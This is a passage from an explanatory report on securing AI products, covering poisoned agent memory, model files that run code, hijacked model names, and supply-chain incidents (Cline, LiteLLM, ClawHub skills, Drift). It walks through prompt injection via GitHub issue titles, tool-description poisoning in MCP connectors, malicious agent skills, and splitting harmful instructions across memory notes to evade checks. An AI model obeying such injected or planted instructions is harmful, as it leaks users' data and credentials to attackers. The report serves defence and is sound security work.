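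Saving only the user's own words gives the best balance in the table for the archive. This rule depends on the user being trustworthy, as an employee with a personal assistant normally is. If the shop's assistant treats customers as its users, it would save whatever a dishonest customer writes.

These restrictions don't remove notes that are already in the memory. To remove them, someone has to be able to read the memory and delete from it. Users can do this if the memory is a list of notes in plain language, but they may be unable to inspect an archive stored as numerical representations. If each note records its source and date, the owner can delete everything that came from one e-mail, including later notes based on it.

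A readable list did not make the attack less likely to succeed with Gemini, though. Without restrictions, the attack succeeded 85% of the time with both types of memory. The list helps only if someone reads it, and the July attack was designed to give the user no reason to. An attacker can also split a harmful instruction into several notes that each look innocent. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* cites work in which this defeated checks on individual entries. It also cites a detector that did well in tests but would almost always raise false alarms on harmless use that followed a similar pattern. Deleting a note also doesn't undo a disclosure the assistant has already made, such as sending a tax return to a stranger.

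## Model files that run code and model names that change hands

Poisoned data changes how a model behaves, but a model file can also contain code that harms the computer that opens it. Suppose the shop downloads a model that sorts photographs of returned grinders. If the file contains hostile code, the code can run as soon as an employee loads the model, with that employee's access to passwords and customer records. This can happen even if the model sorts the photographs correctly.

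Many developers get such models from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish one. In 2025 it hosted more than 2.1 million.

### Why opening a pickle file can run code

A trained model consists mostly of numbers, but a program also needs information about how they fit together. Python, the main programming language for machine learning, comes with a module called pickle that can save almost any object in a program. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object. Python loads the file by carrying out the instructions in order, such as creating a list, putting numbers in it, fetching a function and calling that function with specified values.

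The last two instructions are dangerous because Python's ordinary loader will call the function whatever it does. The function might belong to a machine-learning library and arrange the numbers into a layer of the network, but it might also delete files or start another program.

*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have publicised this danger since 2011. Pickle stayed popular because it is convenient. In March 2025, about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle files in 9.3% of similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Newer publishers may be abandoning the format, but the second figure excludes older models that people still use.

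### What safetensors leaves out

Hugging Face released an alternative format, safetensors, in 2022. A safetensors file contains the model's numbers and a header that gives the name and shape of each block of numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so a program that reads the file only has to copy numbers into memory. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the format moved in April 2026 to the PyTorch Foundation, which also hosts PyTorch, a leading machine-learning framework.

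The numbers are useless without code that does the calculations. For common designs, the developer already has this code in a standard library. For an unusual design, the publisher may supply Python code alongside the numbers, and running it is as risky as loading a pickle file from the same publisher.

A repository can also contain both safetensors and pickle files. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the old pickle file for compatibility, and people who adapt a safetensors model sometimes add a pickle file with their training settings. A safe format also doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights, because a backdoor consists of ordinary numbers.

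### Loaders that promised safety

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares how five machine-learning frameworks and five model-sharing sites handle these risks. It then examines the source code of two loaders supposed to open complete models safely: the "safe mode" of the framework Keras, and Skops, which saves models made with the library scikit-learn. Both describe a model's structure in JSON, a plain-text format, instead of pickle.

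The team found six previously unknown flaws, three in each loader, and each let a model file run code of the attacker's choice. The JSON text is data, but it names the components to build, and the loader runs code to build them. Safety therefore depends on how strictly the loader limits those names. A format that can describe fewer kinds of model is easier to secure. ONNX, for example, builds models from a limited set of mathematical operations, but it can't represent every model and is less suitable for further training.

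The developers repaired all six flaws but disagreed about what safe mode was for. Google's security team, which handles reports about Keras, no longer considered safe mode a reliable barrier, so it declined to treat one of the flaws as a vulnerability and told the researchers that "models are code."

Users trusted safe mode more than Google did. Digregorio and colleagues showed 53 people who had loaded or shared models two short programs that differed only in whether safe mode was on. Of these people, 44 worried that the model could run arbitrary code when safe mode was off, but only 8 did when it was on. The sample is too small to represent the whole field, but the same people judged both programs, so the drop is not due to differences between two groups.

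### Allowing only what a model needs

PyTorch's restricted loader for pickle files can call only a short list of approved functions, and it has been the default since version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% had at least one model that this loader could not load. Some libraries turn the restriction off so that their own models will load.

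PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate list of allowed functions for each library. It starts from the library's definition of a model and finds every type of object that such a model can contain. It then identifies the functions needed to rebuild those objects, and repeats the search for any new types it finds. When someone loads a file, PickleBall blocks every function that is not on the list. If the file refers to something unlisted, PickleBall substitutes a dummy and stops the program only if the program tries to use the dummy. This allows PickleBall to open files that contain unneeded information left over from training.

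The team tested PickleBall on 252 legitimate models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones, most of which earlier researchers had found on Hugging Face. They compared it with PyTorch's restricted loader and two scanners. The scanners inspect files and warn about suspicious ones, but don't control how they load.

| Tool | Type | Malicious models caught, of 84 | Legitimate models accepted, of 252 |
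|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 84 | 201 |
| PyTorch's default | Restricted loader | 84 | 157 |
| ModelScan | Scanner | 75 | 236 |
| ModelTracer | Scanner | 44 | 252 |

Both restricted loaders caught every malicious model. PickleBall accepted 44 more legitimate models than PyTorch's loader and added only about 2% to loading time. But it refused a fifth of the legitimate models, including 36 of the 51 from one popular image-recognition library, and someone who needs one of those models has a reason to turn the protection off. The researchers also had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them.

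An attacker might still do harm by combining functions on the list. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on PickleBall but did not rule one out. Qin and colleagues later found that one of the 84 "malicious" models was harmless, which hardly affects the comparison.

### What scanners catch and miss

Scanners are more convenient because they don't change how models are loaded. Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files and shows a combined label such as "Safe" or "Unsafe". Both attackers and researchers have gotten malicious files past scanners like these.

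In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs (2025) reported finding two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanners had not marked as unsafe. It called the technique "nullifAI". Both models were pickle-based files whose code connected to an outside server and gave whoever controlled that server access to the victim's machine. The models did not imitate any well-known release, and ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of the method than a campaign. It reported no victims. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of the report and repaired its scanner. ReversingLabs sells a competing scanner, but the repair supports its account of the weakness.

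Digregorio and colleagues tested Hugging Face's scanners with the site's permission. Several weeks after the six flaws they had found became public, they uploaded a demonstration file for each. Three were marked "Unsafe" and one never received a label. The other two were marked "Safe" although none of the scanners supported that kind of file, so to a user they looked the same as files that had passed a scan.

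The label "Unsafe" can be wrong too. Qin and colleagues inspected 21 pickle files from popular repositories that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe, and all 21 were harmless. By April 2025 the security company Protect AI had reported unsafe or suspicious features in 51,700 models on Hugging Face, but because of false alarms like these, that total can't be treated as a count of malicious models.

Many false alarms occur because scanners flag functions by name alone. Python's getattr, for example, looks up part of an object. Some image-recognition models use it to find a piece of the network while loading, but an attacker can also use it to find a dangerous function. A scanner that checks only the name has to flag both the harmless file and the malicious one, or neither.

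Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, checks how the file uses the function. It runs the pickle instructions in an imitation of Python's loader that records risky operations without carrying them out. It then discards the routine steps, which cuts the record by almost 90% on average, and uses a language model to check whether the remaining operations make sense as part of rebuilding a model.

The researchers tested DITTO on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. It caught all 92 malicious files in each of three runs and falsely flagged an average of 0.7% of the harmless ones. PickleScan, one of the scanners Hugging Face uses, also caught every malicious file it managed to scan, but it falsely flagged 28.7% of the harmless ones. ModelScan had a lower false-alarm rate of 4.9%, but it failed to process a fifth of all files and missed 8.4% of the malicious ones it did process. DITTO took about four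 seconds per file, while the others took a fraction of a second.

A 0.7% false-positive rate still means many false alarms on a large site. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, DITTO would raise about seven false alarms for every real one.

DITTO's results also depend on which language model it uses as the judge. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes, but with GPT-4.1 nano it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mainly demonstrations that did no real damage. Because the judge reads text from the file, an attacker can also try prompt injection. In a preliminary test, the judge still recognised the attack. This is only weak evidence that it resists prompt injection, since other detectors also did well until attackers adapted to them.

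### A copy with a familiar name

*Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits 1* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model released in April 2026 that finds and removes personal information in text. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found the imitation on Hugging Face on May 7. Its publisher had given it a similar name and copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, but had added an instruction to run an accompanying script. On Windows computers, the script installed a program that stole saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

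The attack did not depend on the model's weights, so storing them in a safe format would not have prevented it. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) advises anyone who ran the files on Windows to erase the machine and replace every credential stored on it. HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical script in six more repositories under another account.

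Before it was removed, the imitation had reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending repositories, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". All but ten of the accounts that liked it had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, one of which was a first name, a last name and three digits.

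The download count is easy to misread even without fraud. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts every request for certain files, usually a small configuration file, including requests that only ask for information about a file without fetching it. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* adds that the site counts repeated downloads by the same user separately. One person with a simple program could therefore produce thousands of "downloads" without fetching the model.

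The figure of 244,000 downloads means that Hugging Face's servers received about that many requests. It does not measure how many people obtained the files, let alone how many ran the script. A download count can also understate use, because a company may download a model once and copy it to hundreds of machines. A high count is poor evidence that the publisher is genuine.

### Abandoned account names

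A model name that was correct when a developer copied it can later fetch the wrong model. Models on Hugging Face are named by account and then by model, and many programs fetch a model by that full name whenever they need it. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that after an owner deleted an account, anyone else could register its name. The new owner could then publish a different model under the old full name.

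Saraf and Balassiano, who work for Unit 42, describe two ways this can happen. If an owner deletes an account and its models, programs that rely on them stop working, so their users at least know something is wrong. The second case is harder to notice. Suppose a company buys a smaller one, moves its models to a new account and deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old names to the new ones, so programs keep working. But if a stranger registers the old account name and recreates a model there, the redirection ends and programs receive the stranger's model.

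Large cloud companies also offered models whose original accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one of these account names from the catalogue of Google's Vertex AI and another from Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, then uploaded models with code that contacted their own server. Deploying the models through the two services gave them access to the environments where the models ran. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names a stranger could claim. They removed their code after the demonstrations and did not report any criminal use of the method.

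After Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models with missing owners and blocking their deployment. The underlying problem remained when they published their findings that September. In Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms*, Garrett Calpouzos of the software company Sonatype called it an old attack under a new name and said that some software registries already use placeholder packages to prevent it. Permanently reserving deleted names would prevent this attack on a site, but not attacks that use look-alike names.

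### What each defence verifies

| Defence | What it verifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safe format | The file contains only numbers and labels | Accompanying code, flaws in the loader, backdoors |
| Restricted loading | The file calls only approved functions | Harmful combinations of those functions, backdoors |
| Scanning | The scanner found nothing it recognises as malicious | New attacks, unsupported files |
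| Exact version, fixed by fingerprint | The files are the same ones the developer chose earlier | Whether those files were safe |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed these exact files | Who holds the key, how the model behaves |
| Isolated loading | Nothing, but it limits what hostile code can reach | Anything inside the isolated environment, the model's answers |

The fingerprint is a hash, like the ones that protect image datasets. Saraf and Balassiano recommend that developers request an exact version of a model by its identifier instead of accepting the latest one. If a stranger takes over the account name, the request fails instead of returning the stranger's model. They also suggest that companies check important models and then keep their own copies. Neither precaution helps if the first version was already malicious.

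A publisher signs a model by using a secret key to compute a signature from the file's fingerprint. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. A signature can therefore prove origin only to someone who knows which public key belongs to the publisher. The people behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed their files with a key of their own, and the signature would have been valid for that key but would have failed a check against OpenAI's.

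A valid signature is not evidence of how a model behaves. If a company unknowingly trains a model on poisoned data and signs it, the backdoored model will still have a valid signature.

Isolation is useful because it doesn't require anyone to recognise the attack. In the Vertex AI demonstration, the researchers' code ran in a container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. On Azure, they obtained the permissions of the service that ran the model, which they describe as a first foothold in the customer's environment. Isolation protects much less if the isolated program still has a powerful credential.

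A developer can also watch what a model does to the computer. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that records a model's requests to the operating system while it loads, runs or trains, and compares them with the few kinds of action each stage normally needs, whatever the file format. In tests that included 77,974 models from Hugging Face and 31 demonstration attacks, the team observed no missed attacks and no false alarms. The tool looks only for attacks on the computer, so it would not detect a backdoor that changes the model's answers. Malware may also behave differently when observed. The program behind the fake Privacy Filter checked whether it was running in a test environment.

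The shop could follow a link from the publisher's website to the grinder model, choose the safetensors version and record its fingerprint. It could then load the model for the first time on a machine with no saved passwords or internet connection. If the model came with a script, an employee would have to read the script before running it, or the shop would have to do without the model.

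## Software packages, agent add-ons and borrowed credentials

The shop's assistant also relies on packages that other people wrote, add-ons from public catalogues, and outside services that hold some of its credentials. An attacker who compromises one of these suppliers can reach many of its customers without attacking each of them.

Suppose 10,000 companies use the same email package, and half of them install the newest version whenever they rebuild their products. Someone who steals the package author's publishing credential can release a version with malicious code, which will run at those 5,000 companies as they rebuild. Some of them have never heard of the package and use it only because another package they chose depends on it. Similarly, if 500 companies each give a chatbot supplier a credential to read their customer records, a thief who breaks into the supplier can copy all 500 credentials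 at once.

### Cline's issue-sorting agent

Cline is a coding agent. Programmers can install its command-line version from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. That version had around 90,000 npm downloads a week, according to a report collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. The company behind Cline keeps its code on GitHub, where anyone can open an "issue" to report a problem.

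On December 21, 2025, Cline set up an automated job in which Claude read and sorted every new GitHub issue. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that any GitHub user could start the job by opening an issue, and that Claude could run commands on the machine running the job. A stranger could therefore put a prompt injection in an issue's title and get Claude to run their commands.

The sorting job could read the code and edit issues, but it couldn't change the code. It shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that released new versions every night. An intruder who controlled the sorting job could leave altered files in the cache. The release job would then load them and run the intruder's code with access to Cline's publishing credentials. Someone who reviewed only the sorting job's permissions could easily have missed this.

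The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw to Cline on January 1, 2026. He tried again by e-mail and direct message, the last time on February 7, but got no answer, according to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026). Khan made the flaw public on February 9. Within 30 minutes, Cline had removed the job and begun replacing its credentials.

Cline replaced the tokens for two extension marketplaces, but its staff deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The management page they checked listed no active tokens, but it did not show this one.

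At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Cline released a corrected version and revoked the token by 11:23 a.m., about eight hours later. At its usual rate, the package would have been downloaded roughly 4,300 times in that period.

The unauthorised version contained the same program as the previous release, plus an instruction to install OpenClaw, another AI agent. OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source project, and Cline reports that nobody received malicious code or lost data. Cline rates the effect on users as low, while Bargury considers the breach as severe as a breach can be. Cline is right about the harm done, but the attacker could have used the same token to send those users a password-stealing program.

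Cline confirms that a third party used the exposed token, but its account does not establish who that was or how they got the token. Khan demonstrated the injection on a copy of Cline's repository and denies having openly tested it on the original.

Bargury searched a public archive of GitHub activity and found that an unknown account had tried the injection on Cline's own repository on January 28. The injection's wording matched Khan's test repository, which had been public. Bargury concludes with "high confidence" that the account's owner stole the token and later used it, probably to demonstrate the flaw. This fits the signs of compromise Khan had found in the nightly release job. But the scripts the account used have been deleted, and the archive shows only that the injection was attempted, not that a token was stolen. Nothing in Bargury's evidence directly connects the account to the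 release three weeks later.

If Bargury is right, the theft happened 12 days before Khan went public, so waiting longer to publish would not have prevented it, but a prompt reply to the January report would have.

Cline checked every version it had released since December 21 and found no other unauthorised ones. It removed the sorting agent, stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and gave up long-lived npm tokens. Staff who replace a credential must now test that the old one no longer works.

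### LiteLLM and a compromised security scanner

LiteLLM is a Python package that passes requests from AI products to model providers, so it often runs where a company keeps its credentials for those providers. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two versions of it containing a program that stole credentials.

*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had already compromised. LiteLLM's build system did not specify a version of Trivy, and it ran the scanner in an environment that also held the company's publishing credentials. The compromised scanner could read those credentials, and the attackers used them to publish directly to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main registry of Python packages, without needing to change LiteLLM's source code.

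PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. PyPI reports that they were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, while Dholakia and Jaff say about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more plausible, because 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be about 3,000 a minute, and LiteLLM is normally downloaded about 1,700 times a minute. Over the longer period, the rate was about 780 a minute. PyPI infers that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM's installations simply take the newest version.

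These downloads include repeated installations by automated systems, so the number of victims is unknown. The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) reports that the attack potentially exposed 500,000 credentials, though attackers may not have used them all.

According to Trend Micro, people noticed the attack because a bug in the malicious program crashed their machines. Even so, the first report reached PyPI 79 minutes after the upload. PyPI says such attacks spread when malware collects publishing tokens from developers' machines, which attackers then use to alter more packages. Another package, telnyx, was attacked in a similar way after the Trivy compromise, and its compromised version was available for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

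PyPI and LiteLLM removed the bad versions. LiteLLM replaced its credentials, paused releases and began separating its security scans from its publishing system.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed, can learn new tasks from add-ons called skills. A skill is mainly a page of instructions, sometimes with scripts. Anyone can publish one on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. OpenClaw's developers warn that skills have access to the agent's tools and data, which may include its user's e-mail and files.

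The security company Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, of which 335 seemed to belong to a single campaign. They were disguised as useful tools, such as video summarisers and cryptocurrency trackers. Their instructions required first installing another program, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found a similar false requirement in 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and described most of the sample as familiar software attacks adapted to skills.

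By February 16, Koi's count of malicious skills had risen to 824 out of more than 10,700, although their share had fallen from 12% to about 8%. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a higher count of at least 1,184, all from twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The totals may differ because the researchers searched at different times and defined "malicious" differently. Neither count measures how many people installed the skills. Publishing a skill required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old, and nobody verified the publisher's identity.

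ClawHub's main fix was to have VirusTotal, a service that combines many malware scanners, check every skill. VirusTotal also uses a language model to summarise what a skill does. ClawHub automatically approves skills that this model classifies as harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It repeats the scans daily. OpenClaw says scanning is "not a silver bullet", because a skill can give an agent harmful instructions in ordinary language without containing any known malware.

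### Misleading descriptions in connectors

A connector can mislead an agent before the agent uses it. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to tools. The connector supplies a written description of each tool, which the product adds to the model's context to guide when the model uses the tool.

An attacker can put instructions for the model in a tool's description. *MCPTox* (2025) credits the security company Invariant Labs with naming this attack "tool poisoning". Willison notes that the model receives the descriptions but users don't normally see them.

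An agent may follow an instruction in a tool's description without calling the tool. Suppose the shop adds a parcel-tracking connector that has no access to the order records, though the assistant does. A misleading description could get the assistant to look up a customer's past orders and include them in a parcel query, which would send them to whoever runs the connector.

*MCPTox* tested this kind of attack on real connectors. According to ClawSafety (2026), the test covered 45 connectors and 20 agents, and the highest attack success rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. These are older models, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones. *MCPTox* also found that injections written for tool results were much less effective when moved into tool descriptions. An agent's score on a test with hostile e-mails may therefore be a poor predictor of how it handles hostile tool descriptions.

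A tool description can also influence an agent without containing an instruction. *MCP-DPT* (2026) describes connectors that advertise their tools as the most accurate so that agents choose those tools over safer alternatives.

These research findings show a weakness but don't document an actual theft like the one at LiteLLM. No single update can remove the weakness, because a model needs descriptions to use its tools. But a product can show users the full description before they approve a connector, and record its fingerprint so that any change requires new approval. It can also keep connectors out of the same task unless they need each other's data.

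### The Salesloft Drift token theft

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens for many of its customers' other systems. An OAuth token lets one service act in another without the user's password. Drift used these tokens to pass sales leads to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records.

An investigation by the Google-owned security company Mandiant, summarised in Salesloft's *Trust Center*, found that an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025 and downloaded some of its code. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from August 8 to at least August 18, the intruder used the tokens to export large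 amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. The intruder then searched the data for passwords and cloud credentials that might open more systems.

No flaw in Salesforce's own software made this possible, and none of the reported steps involved misleading the chatbot's model. The intruder also used stolen tokens to read e-mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and Krebs on Security (2025) lists Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI among the other services for which tokens were stolen.

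Austin Larsen of Google said the company knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. That figure includes organisations that may have lost nothing. The Hacker News (2025) counted only companies that had confirmed they were affected, and listed 22.

On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens. Google warned on August 28 that every token stored in Drift might be compromised, and Salesloft took the chatbot offline from September 5 to 16. Salesloft also replaced its credentials, reduced the privileges of employees and systems, and stopped using personal access tokens on GitHub. Customers who had given Drift other kinds of keys had to revoke those keys themselves at each service. CyberScoop pointed out in September that Salesloft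 had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account. Mandiant wrote in its final summary that the intruder used Salesloft's GitHub tokens, but did not say how the intruder got them.

### Which defences would have helped

The table compares seven defences across these cases. "Partly" means the defence would have reduced the damage or stopped only some versions of the attack.

| Defence | Cline | LiteLLM | ClawHub | Tool descriptions | Drift |
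|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Three-day delay before updates | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| No long-lived publishing tokens | Yes | Probably | No | No | No |
| Provenance records, checked at installation | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reviewed add-ons | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Narrow access | Probably | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
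| AI bill of materials | No | No | No | No | No |

The first four defences work well against someone who hijacks a trusted package, but do little against a malicious author who publishes under their own account or someone who steals credentials from a service. An AI bill of materials prevents none of these attacks, but it can speed up the response.

### Fixed versions and delayed updates

A product can keep a lock file, which lists the exact version and fingerprint of every package it uses. The product then installs the same code each time until someone changes the list. PyPI stresses that version numbers are not enough without fingerprints. It also recommends specifying the exact code revision of each tool in an automated build, because someone with access to the tool's repository can move a version label to different code.

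Pinning software versions protected some of LiteLLM's own users. According to a notice quoted in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, the attack did not affect customers who ran the official container image, which uses pinned versions. If LiteLLM had pinned Trivy to a version from before the compromise, the attackers would probably not have obtained its publishing credentials this way.

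But products have to update eventually. A cooldown makes the installer ignore recently published versions, for example those less than three days old. The unauthorised Cline release lasted eight hours, and the malicious LiteLLM and telnyx versions lasted less than four hours. The Next Web lists two further hijacks from spring 2026 that lasted 90 and 42 minutes. A three-day delay would have protected users from all five.

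If everybody waits to install new packages, some malware may go unnoticed for longer, because users help to find it. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from concerned users, and they might have come later if the program had not crashed machines. But security researchers also scan new packages without waiting for users to install them. Urgent security fixes shouldn't have to wait, so PyPI recommends combining the delay with a vulnerability scanner. Two common update tools already exempt security updates from the delay.

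Neither defence would have helped much on ClawHub, where the first version of a skill was often malicious. A delay helps only if someone removes the skill in the meantime. In research covering February to May 2026, Unit 42 found a skill that was still available in mid-May, although another company had publicly identified it as malicious in March.

An add-on fixed at one version can still fetch new instructions. Unit 42 describes a skill for comparing financial products that downloaded a list from its publisher's website every time it ran. The skill told the agent to recommend products through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations without changing the skill or its fingerprint.

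### Publishing without a stored token

Anyone who copies a conventional publishing token can use it until the owner cancels it. With PyPI's alternative, Trusted Publishers, the package's owner specifies which automated job may publish the package. When that job runs, the build service confirms its identity to PyPI, which gives it a credential that soon expires.

With such a system, Cline would have had no long-lived npm token that anyone could steal or its staff could forget. The attackers who copied LiteLLM's stored credentials would have found nothing they could use later to publish on PyPI. But an intruder who controls the approved job while it is running can still publish through it. Cline's shared cache could have given an intruder that control, so Cline had to fix the cache as well. LiteLLM likewise needed to separate its scanner from its publishing job.

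This method can also produce a provenance record, a signed statement of which source code and automated job produced a package. Cline now publishes one with every npm release. The unauthorised Cline version came from outside the normal release process, so it would not have had a valid record. The malicious LiteLLM versions would not have had one either, because their malicious code was never in the project's main source code.

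The missing record helps only if someone checks for it. An installer that doesn't require records would have installed the packages anyway, so the "Yes" entries in the table assume that earlier releases had records and the installer required them. A record also doesn't show that the code is safe, just as a signature on a model file doesn't. If an intruder had altered Cline's release job through the cache, the resulting package could still have had a genuine record, because it would have come from the real job.

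### How well can anyone review the add-ons?

Reviewing add-ons is the most direct defence against malicious skills, but ClawHub grew too fast for people to do it by hand. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that ClawHub went from 33,399 skills in March to 65,175 in June, a net increase of about 350 a day. Reviewing that many at 15 minutes each would take 11 people working eight hours every day, without counting updates. Users provide little review of their own, since about 78% of the skills had neither a star nor a comment. Of the skills the researchers could analyse, 85% contained signs of sensitive capabilities, such as running commands or accessing the network.

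ClawHub therefore depends on automated scanners, which often disagree. Three scanners covered 61,990 of the skills in June, and for 23,702 of them at least one scanner raised a flag and another did not. To check the scanners, two people with security experience judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The language-model scanner caught 61% of the skills they thought needed attention, compared with 25% for VirusTotal and 22% for a conventional code scanner. The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

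Given these figures, a "clean" label is weak evidence that a skill is harmless. The figures do not mean that VirusTotal misses three quarters of malware, because the reviewers flagged anything that deserved a closer look, including privacy and financial concerns. The rates also may not apply to the whole registry, since the sample came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive from March.

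Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two used the same kind of false requirement as the skills from January, and one hid malware in a file so large that scanners might skip it. ClawHub deleted all five and later added screening by NVIDIA.

An agent's model can recognise a malicious skill too late to prevent harm. In *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, Levine, Lejeail and Mooney describe a malicious skill for Claude Code that their colleagues at the software company Datadog reproduced in a controlled test. The skill's commands ran while Claude Code was still preparing the skill's text for the model. The model then refused to follow the skill, but the commands had already sent out a GitHub credential.

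### Limiting what a supplier can reach

Narrower permissions would have helped in every case, though they would rarely have prevented the attack completely. Cline's sorting agent needed to read issues and add labels, but it did not need to run commands. Without that ability, it could not have altered the shared cache. Cline now requires any future automation of this kind to be read-only and unable to run commands.

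A company could run LiteLLM in a container that holds only the credentials for its model providers. Malware in the package could still steal those, but not a programmer's personal keys or the credentials for the company's other servers. An OpenClaw user could similarly run the agent on a separate machine with no saved passwords, although a malicious skill could still misuse any e-mail account the user connected to the agent.

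A chatbot that collects sales leads mainly needs to create new records. If a customer had allowed Drift to do only that, a thief with Drift's token could have added false leads but not exported old support cases. Some customers may have needed Drift to read existing records too, for example to recognise a returning visitor. They could still have limited which records it could read and kept passwords out of support cases, where the intruder searched for them.

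A service can also restrict where a token is used. Salesloft published the IP addresses that Drift's own traffic came from and told customers to treat any use of Drift's tokens from other addresses as suspicious. If a service had accepted the tokens only from the published addresses, a thief could not have used them from elsewhere. This restriction would not stop an intruder who could send requests from inside Drift's own systems, as the intruder in this case might have been able to do.

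### An inventory of parts and connections

An AI bill of materials is an inventory of the models, data, tools and packages in an AI product. Levine and colleagues recommend recording where each component came from, who owns each agent, the exact version of its model, the tools it can call and the services it can reach. The inventory should include packages between the product and its models. The LiteLLM attack did not affect any model, so a company could not have identified which of its products used LiteLLM from a list of models alone.

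With a complete inventory, the shop's staff could have searched for LiteLLM's two bad versions on March 24 and known within minutes which machines to check, instead of having to look through every product and every programmer's computer. After the Drift theft, companies needed to know which services they had connected to the chatbot, and what each token allowed, before they could revoke everything.

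Inventories of AI applications and credentials are hard to make complete. Datadog found some AI applications in its own systems that contacted model providers directly instead of going through the company's approved gateway. An inventory based on the gateway's traffic would have missed them. Datadog sells software that finds and monitors such applications, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Cline had a similar problem with credentials. Its staff believed they had no active npm tokens left because the list they checked did not include the stolen one.

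## What AI products fail to record

An inventory lists what the shop's assistant can access. The shop also needs records of the assistant's work to find out what it did last Tuesday, and ordinary monitoring doesn't supply them.

### How a leaking service can look healthy

Companies usually monitor whether an online service is running, how fast it responds and how many requests end in an error. These measurements don't show what a model read or did. Suppose the support assistant answers 1,000 e-mails a day in an average of four seconds, and one hostile e-mail gets it to include another customer's address in its reply. The reply goes out normally, so no program reports an error. Even if this e-mail takes twice as long as the rest, the day's average rises only to 4.004 seconds.

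Error counts can rise when a defence works and stay the same when an attack succeeds. If an attacker requests a 900-euro refund for a 60-euro grinder, the refund tool rejects the request, and the rejection may count as an error. If the attacker requests 60 euros for a grinder that isn't broken, the tool pays and reports success.

Monitoring can also fail unnoticed. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that develops common formats for telemetry, the data that programs send out about their own operation. Its *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) describes a workflow in which every service stays available and error rates stay low while one transfer between services silently drops events. An empty dashboard can mean nothing happened or the reporting stopped. The shop could tell the difference by comparing its records with an independent count. If the payment provider lists 212 refunds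 for a week and the assistant's records contain 209, three refunds are missing from the assistant's records.

### A trace of one refund

A trace is a linked record of every step an AI product took on one task. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to deal with the e-mail that demands 900 euros for a cracked grinder. The assistant looks up the order, reads the returns policy and requests a 900-euro refund, which the refund tool rejects. It then requests 60 euros, the employee approves the request, and the payment provider pays it.

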